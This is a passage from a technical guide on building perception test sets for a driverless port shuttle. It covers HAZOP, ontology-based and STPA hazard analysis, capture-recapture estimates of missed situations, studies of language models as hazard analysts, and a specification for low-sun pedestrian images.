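Many developers add a LiDAR, a scanner that measures distance by timing laser pulses, partly as a backup for the camera, but fog can impair both. Zendel, Huemer and colleagues (2023) extended the HAZOP in *Joint Camera and LiDAR Risk Analysis* to look for other situations where both sensors fail. They added the laser emitter as a location, and parameters for the step that combines single measurements into a three-dimensional picture. Five experts wrote 136 entries and linked each to an existing stereo vision entry. For example, the camera doesn't detect a very transparent object, and the laser measures the distance to whatever is behind it.

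They checked three of these shared hazards in A2D2, a driving dataset from Audi. Image classifiers developed with WildDash, a collection of difficult road scenes, selected 3,455 of about 41,000 frames, and people then inspected the laser data for each selected frame.

| Hazard in the camera image | Frames picked out | Laser data also degraded | Strongly degraded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too much light | 2,691 | 228 (8%) | 4 |
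| Particles | 639 | 426 (67%) | 181 |
| Too little light | 125 | 52 (42%) | 14 |

Many of the particle frames show spray from cars on wet motorways. By these figures, a laser scanner would be a good backup for the shuttle in low sun but a poor one in spray. The table shows how often the two problems coincide, but it does not prove a common cause, because the study does not report how often the laser data are degraded in ordinary frames.

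Zendel and colleagues also placed difficult objects about 2.5 metres in front of a low-cost laser scanner. With a glass pitcher, 99% of the measurements were outliers and the average distance was 1.7 metres too long, because much of the laser light passed through the glass to the wall. Retro-reflectors directly facing the scanner returned only a tenth of the normal number of points. Survival suits usually have retro-reflective strips to make dock workers visible to people, and these strips may leave holes in the laser data. A laboratory test of one scanner is not enough to confirm this, but it is a good reason to put the suit on the list for both sensors.

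### Triggering conditions from an ontology

The car industry has its own way of making such a list. The standard ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers harm that occurs even though no part is broken. It requires developers to identify triggering conditions, which are the specific conditions in a scenario that set off a reaction leading to hazardous behaviour. Triggering conditions are a narrower category than HAZOP entries, which only have to describe something that makes perception worse.

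*An Ontology-based Method to Identify Triggering Conditions for Perception Insufficiency* (Xing, Jia and colleagues, 2022) derives the conditions from the physics of the sensor. It uses two ontologies, structured catalogues of concepts with their properties and relations. One covers things in the surroundings, such as pedestrians, leaves, rain and sunlight. The other covers the stages of perception. For a laser scanner, the first stages are sending out the pulse, its path through the air, its reflection and its return to the sensor. The analyst pairs each property with each stage in a table, assumes the worst case and notes how severe the effect would be. Pairing an obstacle's surface material with the reflection stage, for example, leads to a very dark carton that reflects almost no light. The relations between concepts add compound conditions, such as a pedestrian whose legs are hidden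 by traffic barrels and whose clothes match the barrels in colour.

They tried this on an automated road sweeper for parks and campuses, a close relative of the shuttle. Seven things in its surroundings gave 87 triggering conditions. The researchers picked 20 typical ones and staged them with real objects on a campus road, and 15 made the sweeper behave in an unintended way:

| Result | Conditions |
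|---|---|
| Near collision, safety driver intervened | 2 |
| Risky behaviour after a wrong classification | 6 |
| Hesitation in front of a pedestrian | 5 |
| Unintended behaviour without danger | 2 |

When fallen leaves covered the camera, the sweeper drove on as normal because it could not detect that the camera was blocked. The laser scanner still registered the pedestrian, but as a static obstacle, so the sweeper tried to steer around a person who might have started walking. The success rate of 15 in 20 is weak evidence about the other 67 conditions, since the researchers chose which conditions to stage.

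The road-sweeper team derived conditions from sensor physics, whereas Expósito Jiménez and colleagues started from published lists of conditions and traced how each one would affect the vehicle. Their analysis sheet records the cause, consequence for the vehicle, severity, exposure, intended reaction and whether the vehicle's behaviour would deviate from that reaction. Domain experts and developers discuss each row. The sheet includes heavy rain because wet asphalt lengthens the braking distance, a danger that test images cannot reveal.

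### Starting from the accident with STPA

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, starts from the losses that the system must prevent. The analyst draws the control loops and considers every command in them. A command can be dangerous if the controller fails to give it, gives it when it should not, gives it too early or too late, or stops it too soon or holds it too long. For the shuttle, one dangerous case is that the software does not brake when a worker is ahead. The analyst then looks for ways this could happen. For example, the detector may have missed the worker, or it may have found the worker but the message arrived late.

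STPA therefore shows which perception errors are dangerous and in what circumstances, but not what kind of image would make the detector miss the worker, so producing a list for a test set also requires one of the other methods. Xing and colleagues combined the two kinds of analysis. In earlier work, they had used STPA to identify 16 hazardous events for the sweeper. For the field test, they used two events, driving on towards an obstacle and driving on towards a pedestrian, and added the triggering conditions.

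HAZOP is the best choice when a team does not yet know how its system tends to fail, or when it wants a broad list that covers the camera as well as the scene. It takes time and produces many irrelevant entries. An ontology is better once the sensors, the task and the place are fixed, especially if an assessor will ask for evidence under ISO 21448. It produces concrete conditions, but only from concepts that somebody has entered, so an ontology without cranes will never produce a crane floodlight. STPA is most useful before either of them, because it can save a team from collecting thousands of images to test for an error that does no harm. The shuttle's team could begin with a short STPA of braking and steering, run a HAZOP on the camera and the scene, and use sensor physics to check any hazard that the experts dispute.

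### Running the session

The published studies describe their results in much more detail than their meetings, so some of the following advice is judgement.

The CV-HAZOP group combined knowledge of testing, safety analysis and computer vision. The shuttle's group also needs people who know the port, such as a shift foreman, and someone who has maintained outdoor cameras. Five or six people are enough. One leads the discussion and another takes notes. The leader should not be the person who built the detector.

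**How much to cover.** Reading all 947 published entries at one a minute takes a person about 16 hours. A group that chooses twelve parameters of its own and pairs each with the 17 guide words has 204 combinations. At three minutes each, these take about ten hours, best divided into several short sessions. It makes sense for the group to do its own combinations first and then check them against the published list, since people who read the list first will tend to repeat it.

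At least three people should fill in each location separately before anyone discusses it, because the first answer given in a meeting influences the others. Separate sheets also record who thought of what, which the team will need to estimate how many situations they all missed.

Each entry should end up as one sentence that states what an image must show. Two people can test the sentence by applying it separately to the same twenty images, then rewrite it if they disagree. Zendel and colleagues had to revise their list after its first use, so the plan should include time for revision.

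The group should keep a situation on the list even if it seems rare or the detector seems certain to handle it. The group can judge both points later from exposure data and test results, which are better evidence than its members' confidence.

The first pass is complete when every combination has either an entry or a note that nobody could find a meaning for it. The team should then give blank sheets to one more person who has not seen the answers. If that person adds many new entries, the list needs more work. Even a finished list should stay open to new entries. Zendel and colleagues intended theirs to include lessons from systems already in operation.

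### Five rows for the shuttle

The first row combines the position of a light source with the guide words "in front of". The *CV-HAZOP Checklist* interprets this as a light source within the scene, which causes local overexposure and lens reflections. The foreman recognizes this situation from the port, where crane floodlights point down the quay and the winter sun barely rises above the warehouses. A worker standing next to such a light may disappear in the glare. The group has to include the worker in the list entry, since an image of a floodlight on an empty quay tests only for false alarms. The other four rows are also adapted from the checklist.

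| Location, parameter, guide word | Meaning at the port | Consequence | Hazard | List entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light source, position, in front of | Floodlight or low sun in view | Glare around the light | Detector misses a worker beside it | A pedestrian stands right beside a floodlight or the low sun |
| Medium, particles, close | Snowflakes just in front of the lens | Large bright blobs | A flake hides a person or passes for one | Snow falls at night, and a flake lit by the headlights covers part of a pedestrian |
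| Object, reflectance, as well as | Suit with dull fabric and shiny strips | Strips too bright, body nearly black | Detector finds bright bars and no person | A person in a survival suit stands in the headlights with no other light |
| Object, transparency, more | Glass wall of a waiting shelter | Reflections and distortion | Detector misses a person about to step out | A pedestrian stands behind the wet glass of a shelter |
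| Camera optics, transparency, part of | Dried salt on part of the lens | One area of the image is blurred | Pedestrians vanish as they cross that area | Salt blurs part of the image, and a pedestrian is in that part |

The shuttle's coverage table already listed the survival suit and the salty lens as attributes. The developers now have to search their 42 drives for the floodlight, the close snowflake and the glass shelter, which the table did not list. Forty clear days may well include some low sun, and if they include enough, the low-sun half of the first entry belongs in the ordinary test set.

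A HAZOP also tends to miss combinations, since it changes one parameter at a time. The second entry already contains one, because a snowflake close to the lens is brightest when the headlights hit it in the dark. The group can find more by checking which of the five entries could happen together. For example, none of them describes a worker in a survival suit seen through a salty lens with a floodlight behind, which is an ordinary sight on a winter evening at the port.

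## How much an expert list misses, and whether language models help

A group of experts can't check whether its list is complete by rereading it, because they won't notice the absence of a situation they never thought of. They have to compare the list with another team's list or with real accidents, even after spending ten hours on 204 combinations of parameter and guide word, when they will probably believe that the list is nearly complete. Researchers have made such comparisons in a clinic, in process plants and in a defence project, but not in machine perception.

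### Lists checked against other lists and against accidents

Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, compared two methods at a London service where pharmacists monitor patients on the blood thinner warfarin. One group used the structured what-if technique (SWIFT), in which a leader asks what would happen if each step of the work went wrong. The other used healthcare failure mode and effects analysis (HFMEA), which also rates each failure. Each group had three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer, and no one was in both groups. The groups met on the same day, with the same facilitators and the same diagram of the clinic's work.

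| | SWIFT | HFMEA |
|---|---|---|
| Working time | 2 hours | 6 hours |
| Risks listed | 61 | 72 |
| Also on the other list | 17 | 16 |
| Partly on the other list | 11 | 14 |
| Not on the other list | 33 | 42 |

More than half of the risks on each list had no counterpart on the other. Even among the 12 risks that the HFMEA group rated most serious, seven had no match on the SWIFT list and the other five had only a partial one. The two groups had different people and used different methods, so it's unclear from the experiment which caused the disagreement.

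Potts and colleagues then compared both lists with investigations of earlier incidents, staff interviews and the minutes of the service's governance board. Both lists largely omitted communication with family doctors and other services, a key problem in those sources, because the diagram covered only work under the service's own control. The board had also discussed at length the device that measures how fast blood clots, but the lists had little on it. They had nothing on needle safety, even though the clinic takes blood samples.

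In *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, Suokas and Pyy (1988) collected 51 descriptions of accidents and disturbances from seven Finnish process plants and 18 more from a data bank. For each contributing cause, they judged whether HAZOP or any of three other methods would have identified it in an analysis of the whole plant. They judged that 55% of the causes would have been identified: 66% of physical causes, 49% of human ones, and 33% of those in management and information. Maintenance errors were among the hardest to identify. The true shares may be lower, because nobody ran the analyses on these plants, and knowing a cause makes it easy to believe that a method would have found it.

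Suokas had earlier compared analyses that people had actually carried out. According to Caseley, Guerra and Froome, in *Measuring Hazard Identification*, HAZOP found 89% of the hazards within its scope that all the methods together identified, and 71% of those in accident reports. In one case the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards. In *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, Suokas attributes many omissions to the search itself, which works more like a rule of thumb than an algorithm, so two teams can follow the procedure correctly and still produce different lists.

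Caseley and colleagues had two hazard lists for the same product, from two companies competing for a British defence contract for equipment on a land vehicle. Both companies worked from the same user requirements and safety standard, used HAZOP along with checklists and past experience, and spent nearly the same number of hours. An independent safety auditor matched the lists halfway through the project, and another auditor, who did not know the first result, matched them again at the end.

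| | Company 1 | Company 2 | On both lists | Different hazards in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway | 45 | 33 | 22 | 56 |
| End | 40 | 41 | 35 | 46 |

The halfway figures leave out optional features that the customer later dropped. The unmatched hazards included two ordinary ones, excessive vibration on one list and inadequate ventilation on the other. By the end, each list contained at least 85% of the other's hazards, which looks much better than the clinic's result, but the two lists together had shrunk from 56 different hazards to 46. Design changes may explain some of this. The second auditor may also have accepted looser matches, which would raise the agreement without anyone having found more hazards.

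These percentages do not transfer directly to a perception list. Most entries on such a list concern light, weather and surfaces, and the methods in Suokas and Pyy's study did best on physical causes. But a process plant has a drawing that shows every pipe, and there is no equivalent for everything that may turn up on a quay. I therefore do not expect the shuttle's team to do much better than the analysts at the plants.

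The effect of scope probably does carry over to the shuttle. Both clinic groups left out what lay outside their diagram, and the shuttle's team also starts from a diagram, which runs from the light source to the algorithm. That diagram doesn't include a mechanic who refits the camera a degree too low or cleans the lens with an oily cloth, so the team should go through cleaning and repair separately.

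### Estimating what two teams both missed

Biologists estimate an animal population by marking the animals they catch, releasing them and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. This is capture-recapture, and it also works on lists. Suppose team A finds $n_A$ situations, team B finds $n_B$, and $m$ are on both lists. If team B is as likely to find the situations on team A's list as any others, it has found the same share of team A's list as of all $N$ situations:

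$$\frac{m}{n_A} = \frac{n_B}{N}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad N = \frac{n_A\, n_B}{m}$$

Suppose team A finds 40 entries and team B finds 35, with 20 in common. Team B has found half of team A's entries, so its 35 entries should be half of all the entries there are to find, and the estimated total is 40 × 35 / 20 = 70. Together the teams have found 40 + 35 − 20 = 55 different entries, which leaves about 15 that both missed. For the clinic, Potts and colleagues counted each partial match as half a match and estimated 190 risks, of which the two groups had found about 110.

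Such an estimate is imprecise even when its assumptions hold. With lists of this size, the usual 95% interval runs from about 56 to 83 situations, so both teams may have missed as few as 1 or as many as 28. The estimate also depends on what counts as a match. If the person comparing the lists accepts five more loosely similar pairs, the overlap is 25, the estimate drops to 56, and only 6 situations appear to be missing. With five fewer pairs, the estimate rises to 93 and 33 appear to be missing. The two researchers who compared the clinic's lists agreed only moderately at first, and had to add a category for partial matches to settle their differences.

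A worse problem is that some situations are easier to think of than others. Suppose that there are really 120 situations, that both teams consist of camera engineers, and that 40 of the situations are obvious to camera engineers while the other 80 are familiar mainly to people who work on the quay:

| Situations | True number | Team A finds | Team B finds | Expected on both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
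| Obvious to camera engineers | 40 | 30 | 25 | 18.75 |
| Familiar mainly on the quay | 80 | 10 | 10 | 1.25 |
| All | 120 | 40 | 35 | 20 |

Within each row the teams work independently, so the expected overlap is the product of their two counts divided by the true number of situations, for example 30 × 25 / 40 = 18.75. The totals and the estimate of 70 are the same as before, but the number of situations that both teams missed has risen from 15 to 65. Nearly all of the overlap comes from the obvious situations, which makes the teams look far more thorough than they are. Situations that neither team could have thought of raise the true total but don't change the estimate.

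Caseley and colleagues describe an extreme case in which one team lists 30 hazards and a hasty second team lists only the 20 most obvious, all of them on the first list. The formula then gives a total of 30, as if the first list were complete.

The estimate can also be too high. If one team consists of engineers and the other of dock workers, their lists will overlap very little, which inflates the estimate. Using such different teams is still the better way to find situations, since each team covers what the other doesn't know. When both teams have similar training, the shuttle's operator should treat the estimate as a minimum. A high estimate is a good reason to hold another session, but the operator shouldn't stop just because the estimate is low.

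### What language models find and what they get wrong

A large language model could serve as an extra team at almost no cost. In an early trial, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used ChatGPT for an STPA of automatic emergency braking. They found it too unreliable without human intervention but thought a carefully designed collaboration might outperform human experts. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites two other evaluations in which at most about half of the models' output was correct.

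Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test for HAZOP in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* They gave four models, including GPT-4o and Gemini, the same piping diagram and had each write complete HAZOP worksheets. All four scored above 86% for textual similarity to an expert's worksheet, but only 19 to 37% of the scenarios made sense for the plant. A worksheet can evidently read like an expert's and still be mostly wrong, so the shuttle's team should not judge a model's list by how professional it sounds.

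In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on a harder set of car hazard cases. They assembled 3,000 cases from industrial safety analyses and ran nine models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 1,000 of them. In every case, the malfunction is that a car produces drive force when it should not. Given this malfunction and a situation, with road layout, weather, visibility, speeds and other road users, the model describes what could happen and who is at risk, and rates the risk. Another language model scored the descriptions from 0 to 1 against those of certified engineers, and a sample of its scores agreed well with engineers' own ratings.

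With worked examples in the prompt, all nine models scored above 0.95 for naming the people at risk, but the best score for describing how the malfunction leads to an accident in the given situation was 0.20. The models tended to leave out bends, slippery surfaces and poor visibility, which are the kind of detail that a perception list consists of. Some of the low scores may be unfair. In one example that Wu and colleagues print, the engineers' description has the car going downhill, but the printed scenario doesn't mention a slope.

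The risk ratings were also weak. The best model scored 0.261, where 1 means every safety level is right, and a few simple rules scored 0.171, higher than 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. This matters less for the shuttle's list, since people can do the rating later. More importantly, *SAFARI* supplies the situation, so it does not test whether a model can think of one that the experts missed.

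We can't answer that question from Lee and colleagues' figures either, because a valid scenario may be one that every expert would have named. Still, the shuttle's team loses only the time it takes to reject a wrong suggestion. If a model proposes 100 situations and about a quarter make sense, reading all 100 at one a minute takes less than two hours, and finding a few new ones would justify that time.

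### Reading the model's list first

The stage at which experts see the model's list may matter more. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, argues that a safety engineer who starts from a model's analysis will find fewer hazards than one who starts without it, because the model's categories limit what the engineer looks for. Checking the model's entries also leaves less time to search for other hazards, and an engineer may doubt a hazard that the model did not mention. Managers who see a draft appear in minutes may also shorten the schedule.

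Siddique turns this into a calculation, in which a person alone finds 85% of the hazards and a model alone finds 65%. It compares four ways of dividing the work:

| Way of working | Who does what | Calculated share found |
|---|---|---|
| Model first | The model writes a list, and a person reviews and extends it | 68% |
| Separate lists | Three people and the model work independently, and a lead analyst merges the results | 88% |
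| Clerical help | People do the analysis, and the model formats it and checks references to standards | 84% |
| People first | A person completes a list, then asks the model for gaps | 90% |

For the model-first arrangement, Siddique assumes that a person keeps 80% of their ability after the model has framed the problem, 30% of that after checking the model's entries, 70% of that after self-doubt, and 60% of that after the schedule shrinks, which leaves about 10%. The person then finds only about 8.6% of the hazards that the model missed. Since the model finds 65% of the hazards, the two together find 65% + 0.35 × 8.6%, or about 68%.

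Siddique chose these percentages as plausible values and states that they are "not empirically measured in safety engineering workflows". Some of the comparisons are also uneven, because the figure for separate lists assumes three people, whereas the model-first and people-first figures assume one. With one person, the same formula gives 84% for separate lists, slightly less than the person finds alone. That can't be right, because adding a second list doesn't remove anything from the first. The formula subtracts 12 percentage points for blind spots that people and models share, but the figure for a person alone includes no such deduction.

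The advantage of having people work before the model also depends on time. Siddique's example cuts the schedule by 40% only when the model goes first. With that cut in both orders, the formulas give 68% for model first and 67% for people first, and with no cut in either, they give 70% and 90%. If the theory is right, putting people first helps only when managers leave the experts their full time. The paper also gives 74% as the share a model must find by itself before going first does no harm, but its formula gives 84%.

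Experiments on ordinary brainstorming offer some evidence. In *Timing Matters* (2025), Qin, Yang and colleagues asked 60 people to think of arguments for a claim about health. Those who had GPT-4 from the start submitted 3.9 ideas on average, compared with 5.6 for those who first had to write three of their own, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.063). Part of the difference may come from the requirement to write three, and the second group also worked longer. A clearer result was that the ideas of people who started with the model overlapped more with the model's. In randomised experiments in *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024), people who had seen a model's strategies kept producing more similar ideas even after they lost access to it.

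Other results are more favourable to models. *Brainstorming with a Generative Language Model* (2025) asked 75 people, nearly all informatics students, for ways to reduce food waste. Those who could request suggestions from GPT-3.5 came up with fewer ideas of their own (a median of 4, compared with 5), but their lists, including the model's ideas, were longer (7 compared with 5) and covered more categories (5 compared with 3). *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2024) found, in a study of more than 800 people, that heavy exposure to AI ideas made people's ideas more diverse as a group. Another study, summarised in the Mack Institute's *New in Nature*, found that ideas were less diverse with ChatGPT when people invented toys from a brick and a fan.

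There is decent evidence that a model lengthens a list, and mixed evidence that it narrows what people think of. None of these experiments involved safety engineers or hazards. I would still have the experts write their lists first, because this takes little effort and showing them the model's list first spoils the capture-recapture estimate. Suppose two teams each copy the same 30 entries from a model and add ten of their own, two of which coincide. Each team then has 40 entries, 32 of them shared, so the estimated total is 50. Together they have 48 different entries, so only two situations appear to be missing, however many the model left out.

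For the shuttle, the experts should fill in their separate sheets before anyone uses a language model. The model then gets the description of the shuttle and the port, and the table of parameters and guide words, but not the experts' answers. After merging all the answers, the group can give the combined list to a model and ask what is missing. The group should record who or what proposed each entry, so that it can later see whether the model's suggestions were worth the time.

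### Would a guide word have found it?

Recent accidents and near misses are another outside check on an expert list. In June 2026 the American driverless taxi company Waymo recalled almost 4,000 of its cars. According to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, some of the cars had driven past signs marking a motorway ramp as closed. ABC11's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) locates the incidents in San Francisco and Phoenix and attributes them to software that could not recognise construction zones and ramp closures.

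The vision HAZOP could easily have missed this, since a camera can capture a closure sign in plain view on a clear day without losing any information. The guide word "where else", applied to an object's position, might have suggested cones in a lane where cars normally drive. A HAZOP of the driving task would have found the closed ramp at once, by applying "no" to "access to the ramp". The choice of parameters mattered more than the guide words. The shuttle's team should add parameters for what signs, barriers and markings mean, such as whether a lane on the quay is open.

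Waymo's cars also drove past stopped school buses in Atlanta and Austin that had their red lights flashing and stop arms out. Wilson (2026), in *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*, reports that the company updated its software and recalled 3,067 vehicles, but the violations continued. The guide word "temporal periodic", applied to the brightness of a light source, leads directly to a flashing lamp, which may be dark in some of the camera's images. At the port, the same combination would suggest the beacon on a forklift truck. But a car that passes a bus may have missed the lights, or it may have detected them and applied the wrong rule, and a test set for pedestrian detection would not reveal either error.

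Anyone who already knows the incident can find one of the 17 guide words that fits it. A fairer test would give the blank sheets to people who have not heard of it. A missing list entry was also probably not the problem, since any American driver could have named both situations without a guide word, and Waymo certainly knew about school buses by the time of the recall.

Only reports from the road could show that the fix was not enough. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, Waymo said its corrected software was fully deployed on 17 November 2025. NHTSA, the American road safety agency, found that most of the reported incidents came after that date, and on 6 November 2026 it opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked.

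Suokas and Pyy recommended collecting operating experience for the same reason, to complement engineers' design-stage analysis. The shuttle can record a short clip whenever it brakes hard, an attendant intervenes, or the camera and laser scanner disagree. Once a month, someone checks whether each event matches an entry on the list. If 24 of the first winter's 30 events do, the list has covered 80%, which the team can compare with the 71% that Suokas found for HAZOP and accident reports.

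If both sensors miss a worker who steps out of the way in time, nothing triggers a recording, so these clips won't include the failure. The operator therefore also needs people to review a random sample of ordinary footage, including quiet hours. Field monitoring can't replace the list, because it finds a situation only after the shuttle has met it, perhaps with someone in front of it. When monitoring finds a new situation, the team should add it to the list and work out which parameter was missing from its sheets, because the list may lack other situations for the same reason.

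## Turning list entries into real, labelled test images

The shuttle's team may now have sixty situations on its list and one winter to photograph them. Before taking any photos, the team has to decide which situations to photograph first and write down which images count as examples of each.

### Deciding what to photograph first

Lohn reproduces the scheme for ranking dangers in ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for faults in electronics. Safety engineers rate severity from 1 (light or moderate injuries) to 3 (injuries that people may not survive), exposure from 1 (very low probability) to 4 (high probability), and controllability from 1 (easy to control) to 3 (difficult or impossible). A table then gives the safety level, which matches the sum of the three ratings. A total of 10 means level D, the strictest, while 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Lower totals need no level.

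Controllability hardly varies across the shuttle's list, because it depends mainly on whether someone aboard can brake in time. The team can replace it with the expected loss of detection performance, from 1 (slight) to 3 (severe). With invented ratings, the five entries from the HAZOP session would rank like this:

| Entry | Severity | Exposure | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian against the low sun on a wet quay | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 |
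| Survival suit in the headlights, no other light | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Pedestrian behind a patch of salt on the lens | 3 | 4 | 2 | 9 |
| Snowflake close to the lens at night | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| Pedestrian behind the wet glass of a shelter | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 |

The shelter has a lower severity because the shuttle slows down to stop there. The totals decide only the order of work. An entry with a low total stays on the list, and if the winter ends before its turn comes, it should be marked as untested in the results.

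The exposure rating has to come from the port, because a situation that is rare in recordings made elsewhere may be common there. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) classes night driving as rare because 88% of its 1,000 driving scenes show daytime. The shuttle would do much of its work in the dark at a northern port in December.

Expected loss is the least reliable of the three ratings. Willers and colleagues warn that people can hardly tell in advance which rare situations will be critical for a network. A pilot with about twenty images per entry gives a better estimate than guessing. The team can safely use its own detector in the pilot, provided it uses the results only to decide which entries come first, not to choose images for the test set.

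### Grading the distance from the training data

Lohn also proposes grading situations into five levels by their distance from the training data: in-distribution, near-distribution, somewhat OOD, far OOD and very far OOD. Certifiers would estimate how often a system will meet inputs at each level and match that estimate to the performance they require at that level. Lohn mentions statistical distances between distributions but thinks rough levels may be the most that certifiers can manage.

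Lohn does not define the levels, so the shuttle's team needs a rule of its own. It could use the coverage table and call a value common if it occurs in at least five drives, and rare if it occurs in one to four:

| Level | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | All values common | Dark coat on a clear, dry day |
| Near-distribution | One value rare, the rest common | Dark coat on a clear, dry night under street lamps |
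| Somewhat OOD | One value absent, the rest common | Low sun on a wet quay |
| Far OOD | Two values absent or rare | Survival suit on an unlit quay |
| Very far OOD | Three or more values absent or rare | Snowflake close to the lens at night, on a snow-covered road |

The third example assumes that the forty clear days include enough low sun, which leaves only the wet ground missing.

Images further from the training data do not always reduce accuracy more. Lohn damaged 1,000 ImageNet photographs in ten ways, each at ten strengths, and tested five classifiers on them. Accuracy mostly fell gradually as the damage increased, at a rate that depended on the network and the type of damage. Many small scattered patches did more harm than one large patch covering the same area, so ordinary snowfall may be worse for the shuttle than one big flake. The test set therefore needs mild and severe examples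 of each situation, and a written rule for telling them apart.

### A specification for one entry

The entry with the highest total is the pedestrian against the low sun. The HAZOP group's wording also covered floodlights, which get a specification of their own because they shine at other times and from other heights. A specification for the sun might look like this:

| Item | Rule |
|---|---|
| Must be visible | Sun less than 10° above the horizon, with its glare in the image; wet ground that reflects it; at least one pedestrian whose outline touches the glare |
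| Distance | Pedestrian 5 to 30 m away, in or beside the shuttle's path |
| Grade "low" | The whole outline of the pedestrian is clear |
| Grade "high" | Glare or its reflection hides part of the outline |
| Grade "hidden" | An annotator cannot find the pedestrian in this image alone |
| Exclusions | Rain, snow or salt on the lens; floodlights; pedestrians of whom less than a tenth shows from behind an object |
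| Labels | One box around each person's whole body, including parts that the glare hides; no box around a reflection |
| Comparison image | Same camera, same place and wet ground, with the sun behind a cloud |
| Record | Date, time, position, camera, drive, and how the team found the image |

The 30-metre limit is based on the shuttle's stopping distance. At 20 km/h, the shuttle needs about 13 metres to stop, assuming a one-second delay and gentle braking at 2 metres per second squared because some passengers stand. The limit is more than twice that distance, so failing to detect a pedestrian beyond it does little harm.

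The rule about reflections prevents disagreement between annotators. Wet ground reflects a person upside down, and if one annotator draws a box around the reflection and another does not, the same detector output counts as right in one image and wrong in another. The team also needs images of the same glare without pedestrians, to count false alarms.

### Obtaining the images

Because the sun's position is predictable, a camera crew can work out where and when it will be low and straight ahead, then wait for a day when it comes out after rain. Targeted recording like this provides the right camera and place, but it is slow. The collection of 1,000 scenes that lists night as a rare condition took two years to record and totals two and a half hours.

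*PEDESTRIAN* (2025) applies the same approach to software that detects obstacles on the pavement through a camera worn on a pedestrian's chest. The researchers first identified the kinds of obstacle that occur in Nicosia, Cyprus, then filmed several videos of each kind with smartphones at chest height and extracted single frames. This method is cheap and follows a list from the start, but all the images come from one city.

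A company with a large fleet can search its existing recordings. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin et al., 2025) describes how Waymo searched logs of 6.39 million miles for rare situations, such as pedestrians crossing in poor visibility. Automatic rules and a language model picked out 6,888 miles, about 0.1%, and human reviewers kept roughly 30% of what the search found. At that rate, the shuttle's 42 drives would yield almost nothing. Waymo's labels are ratings of possible paths for the car and don't mark objects, so anyone testing pedestrian detection would have to draw bounding boxes around the pedestrians.

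Public video has far more variety than one crew could record. The benchmark in *Evaluating Video LLMs' Understanding of Corner Cases in Autonomous Driving* (2026) has 1,709 clips in 88 categories, all from existing video collections. But five annotators needed four months to select and annotate 314 clips from one of those collections. Existing data may also show the relevant hazard but be labelled for a different task. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of street datasets, lists a sun-glare dataset whose labels are for traffic signs.

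Staging gives the most control. For *DarkDriving*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had an automated car follow the same paths past parked cars by day and by night on a closed 69-acre test field, with twelve arrangements of street lamps and headlights. Software matched day and night images taken within 5 cm of each other, which gave 13,811 pairs. Four people then removed pairs with different contents or poor alignment, leaving 9,538. The researchers labelled only cars, because the field had little other traffic.

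The shuttle's team could ask a volunteer in a survival suit to stand on marked spots, once in the glare and once when a cloud covers the sun, so that each pair of images shows the same person in the same place. But a staged scene contains only what someone thought to put there, so the team should combine it with recordings of real work on the quay.

### WildDash: a test set built from a HAZOP list

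Zendel (2023), in *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications*, collects the papers on two versions of WildDash, which applies the CV-HAZOP list to road scenes. The task is semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns every pixel to a class such as road, person or car. Zendel's team cut and reworded the list for this task, as it had done for stereo vision, and then merged the hazards into ten groups. It did this partly because real footage does not always provide enough images of each hazard, and partly because the cause of an effect is often unclear. For example, blur can come from movement or a badly focused lens.

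The team searched YouTube for dashcam videos with at least one hazard and selected about 1,800 frames. It graded each frame "none", "low" or "high" for all ten groups. "High" means the hazard clearly affects large parts of the image or the appearance of people or vehicles. The first version has 70 images with public labels and 141 with secret labels, plus 15 images that fall outside the task. The second version has 5,032 images, with footage from more than 150 countries.

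The labelling rules were based on those of Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes mostly from German cities, and needed additions for the rest of the world. They labelled three-wheeled motor taxis as motorcycles and construction vehicles as trucks. The second version added classes for vans and pickups, which other datasets had divided between cars and trucks. The shuttle's team will have to settle similar questions, such as whether the driver of a forklift counts as a pedestrian, before labelling starts.

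In the table below, the scores from the first version are mean intersection over union. For each class, this is the number of pixels that both the network and the label assign to the class, divided by the number that either assigns to it, and the score is the average over all classes. The last column shows the relative loss in score that Zendel's team measured in the second version, using a different network and a score that also requires it to separate individual people and vehicles.

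| Hazard | None | Low | High | Loss in second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overexposure and glare | 32.2 | 23.5 | 17.0 | 15.7% |
| Underexposure | 31.5 | 31.0 | 20.8 | 28.4% |
| Blur | 29.0 | 32.2 | 26.6 | 22.6% |
| Dirt, drops or reflections on the windscreen | 31.8 | 28.5 | 27.8 | 28.7% |
| Fog, rain or snow in the air | 30.2 | 29.3 | 29.3 | 30.0% |
| Unusual road covering | 31.0 | 28.6 | 32.8 | 46.6% |

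Glare did the most damage in the first version and the least of these six in the second, while road covering went from doing none to doing the most. The images, networks and scores all differ between versions, so the results do not show why the effects changed. Zendel suspects that the first version's group for fog, rain and snow gave erratic results because it mixed fog and heavy rain with slight snowfall. The shuttle's team should therefore not base its rating for expected loss on a single published figure.

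The measure of loss has a flaw of its own. WildDash calculates the impact of a hazard from the scores $s$ at the three grades:

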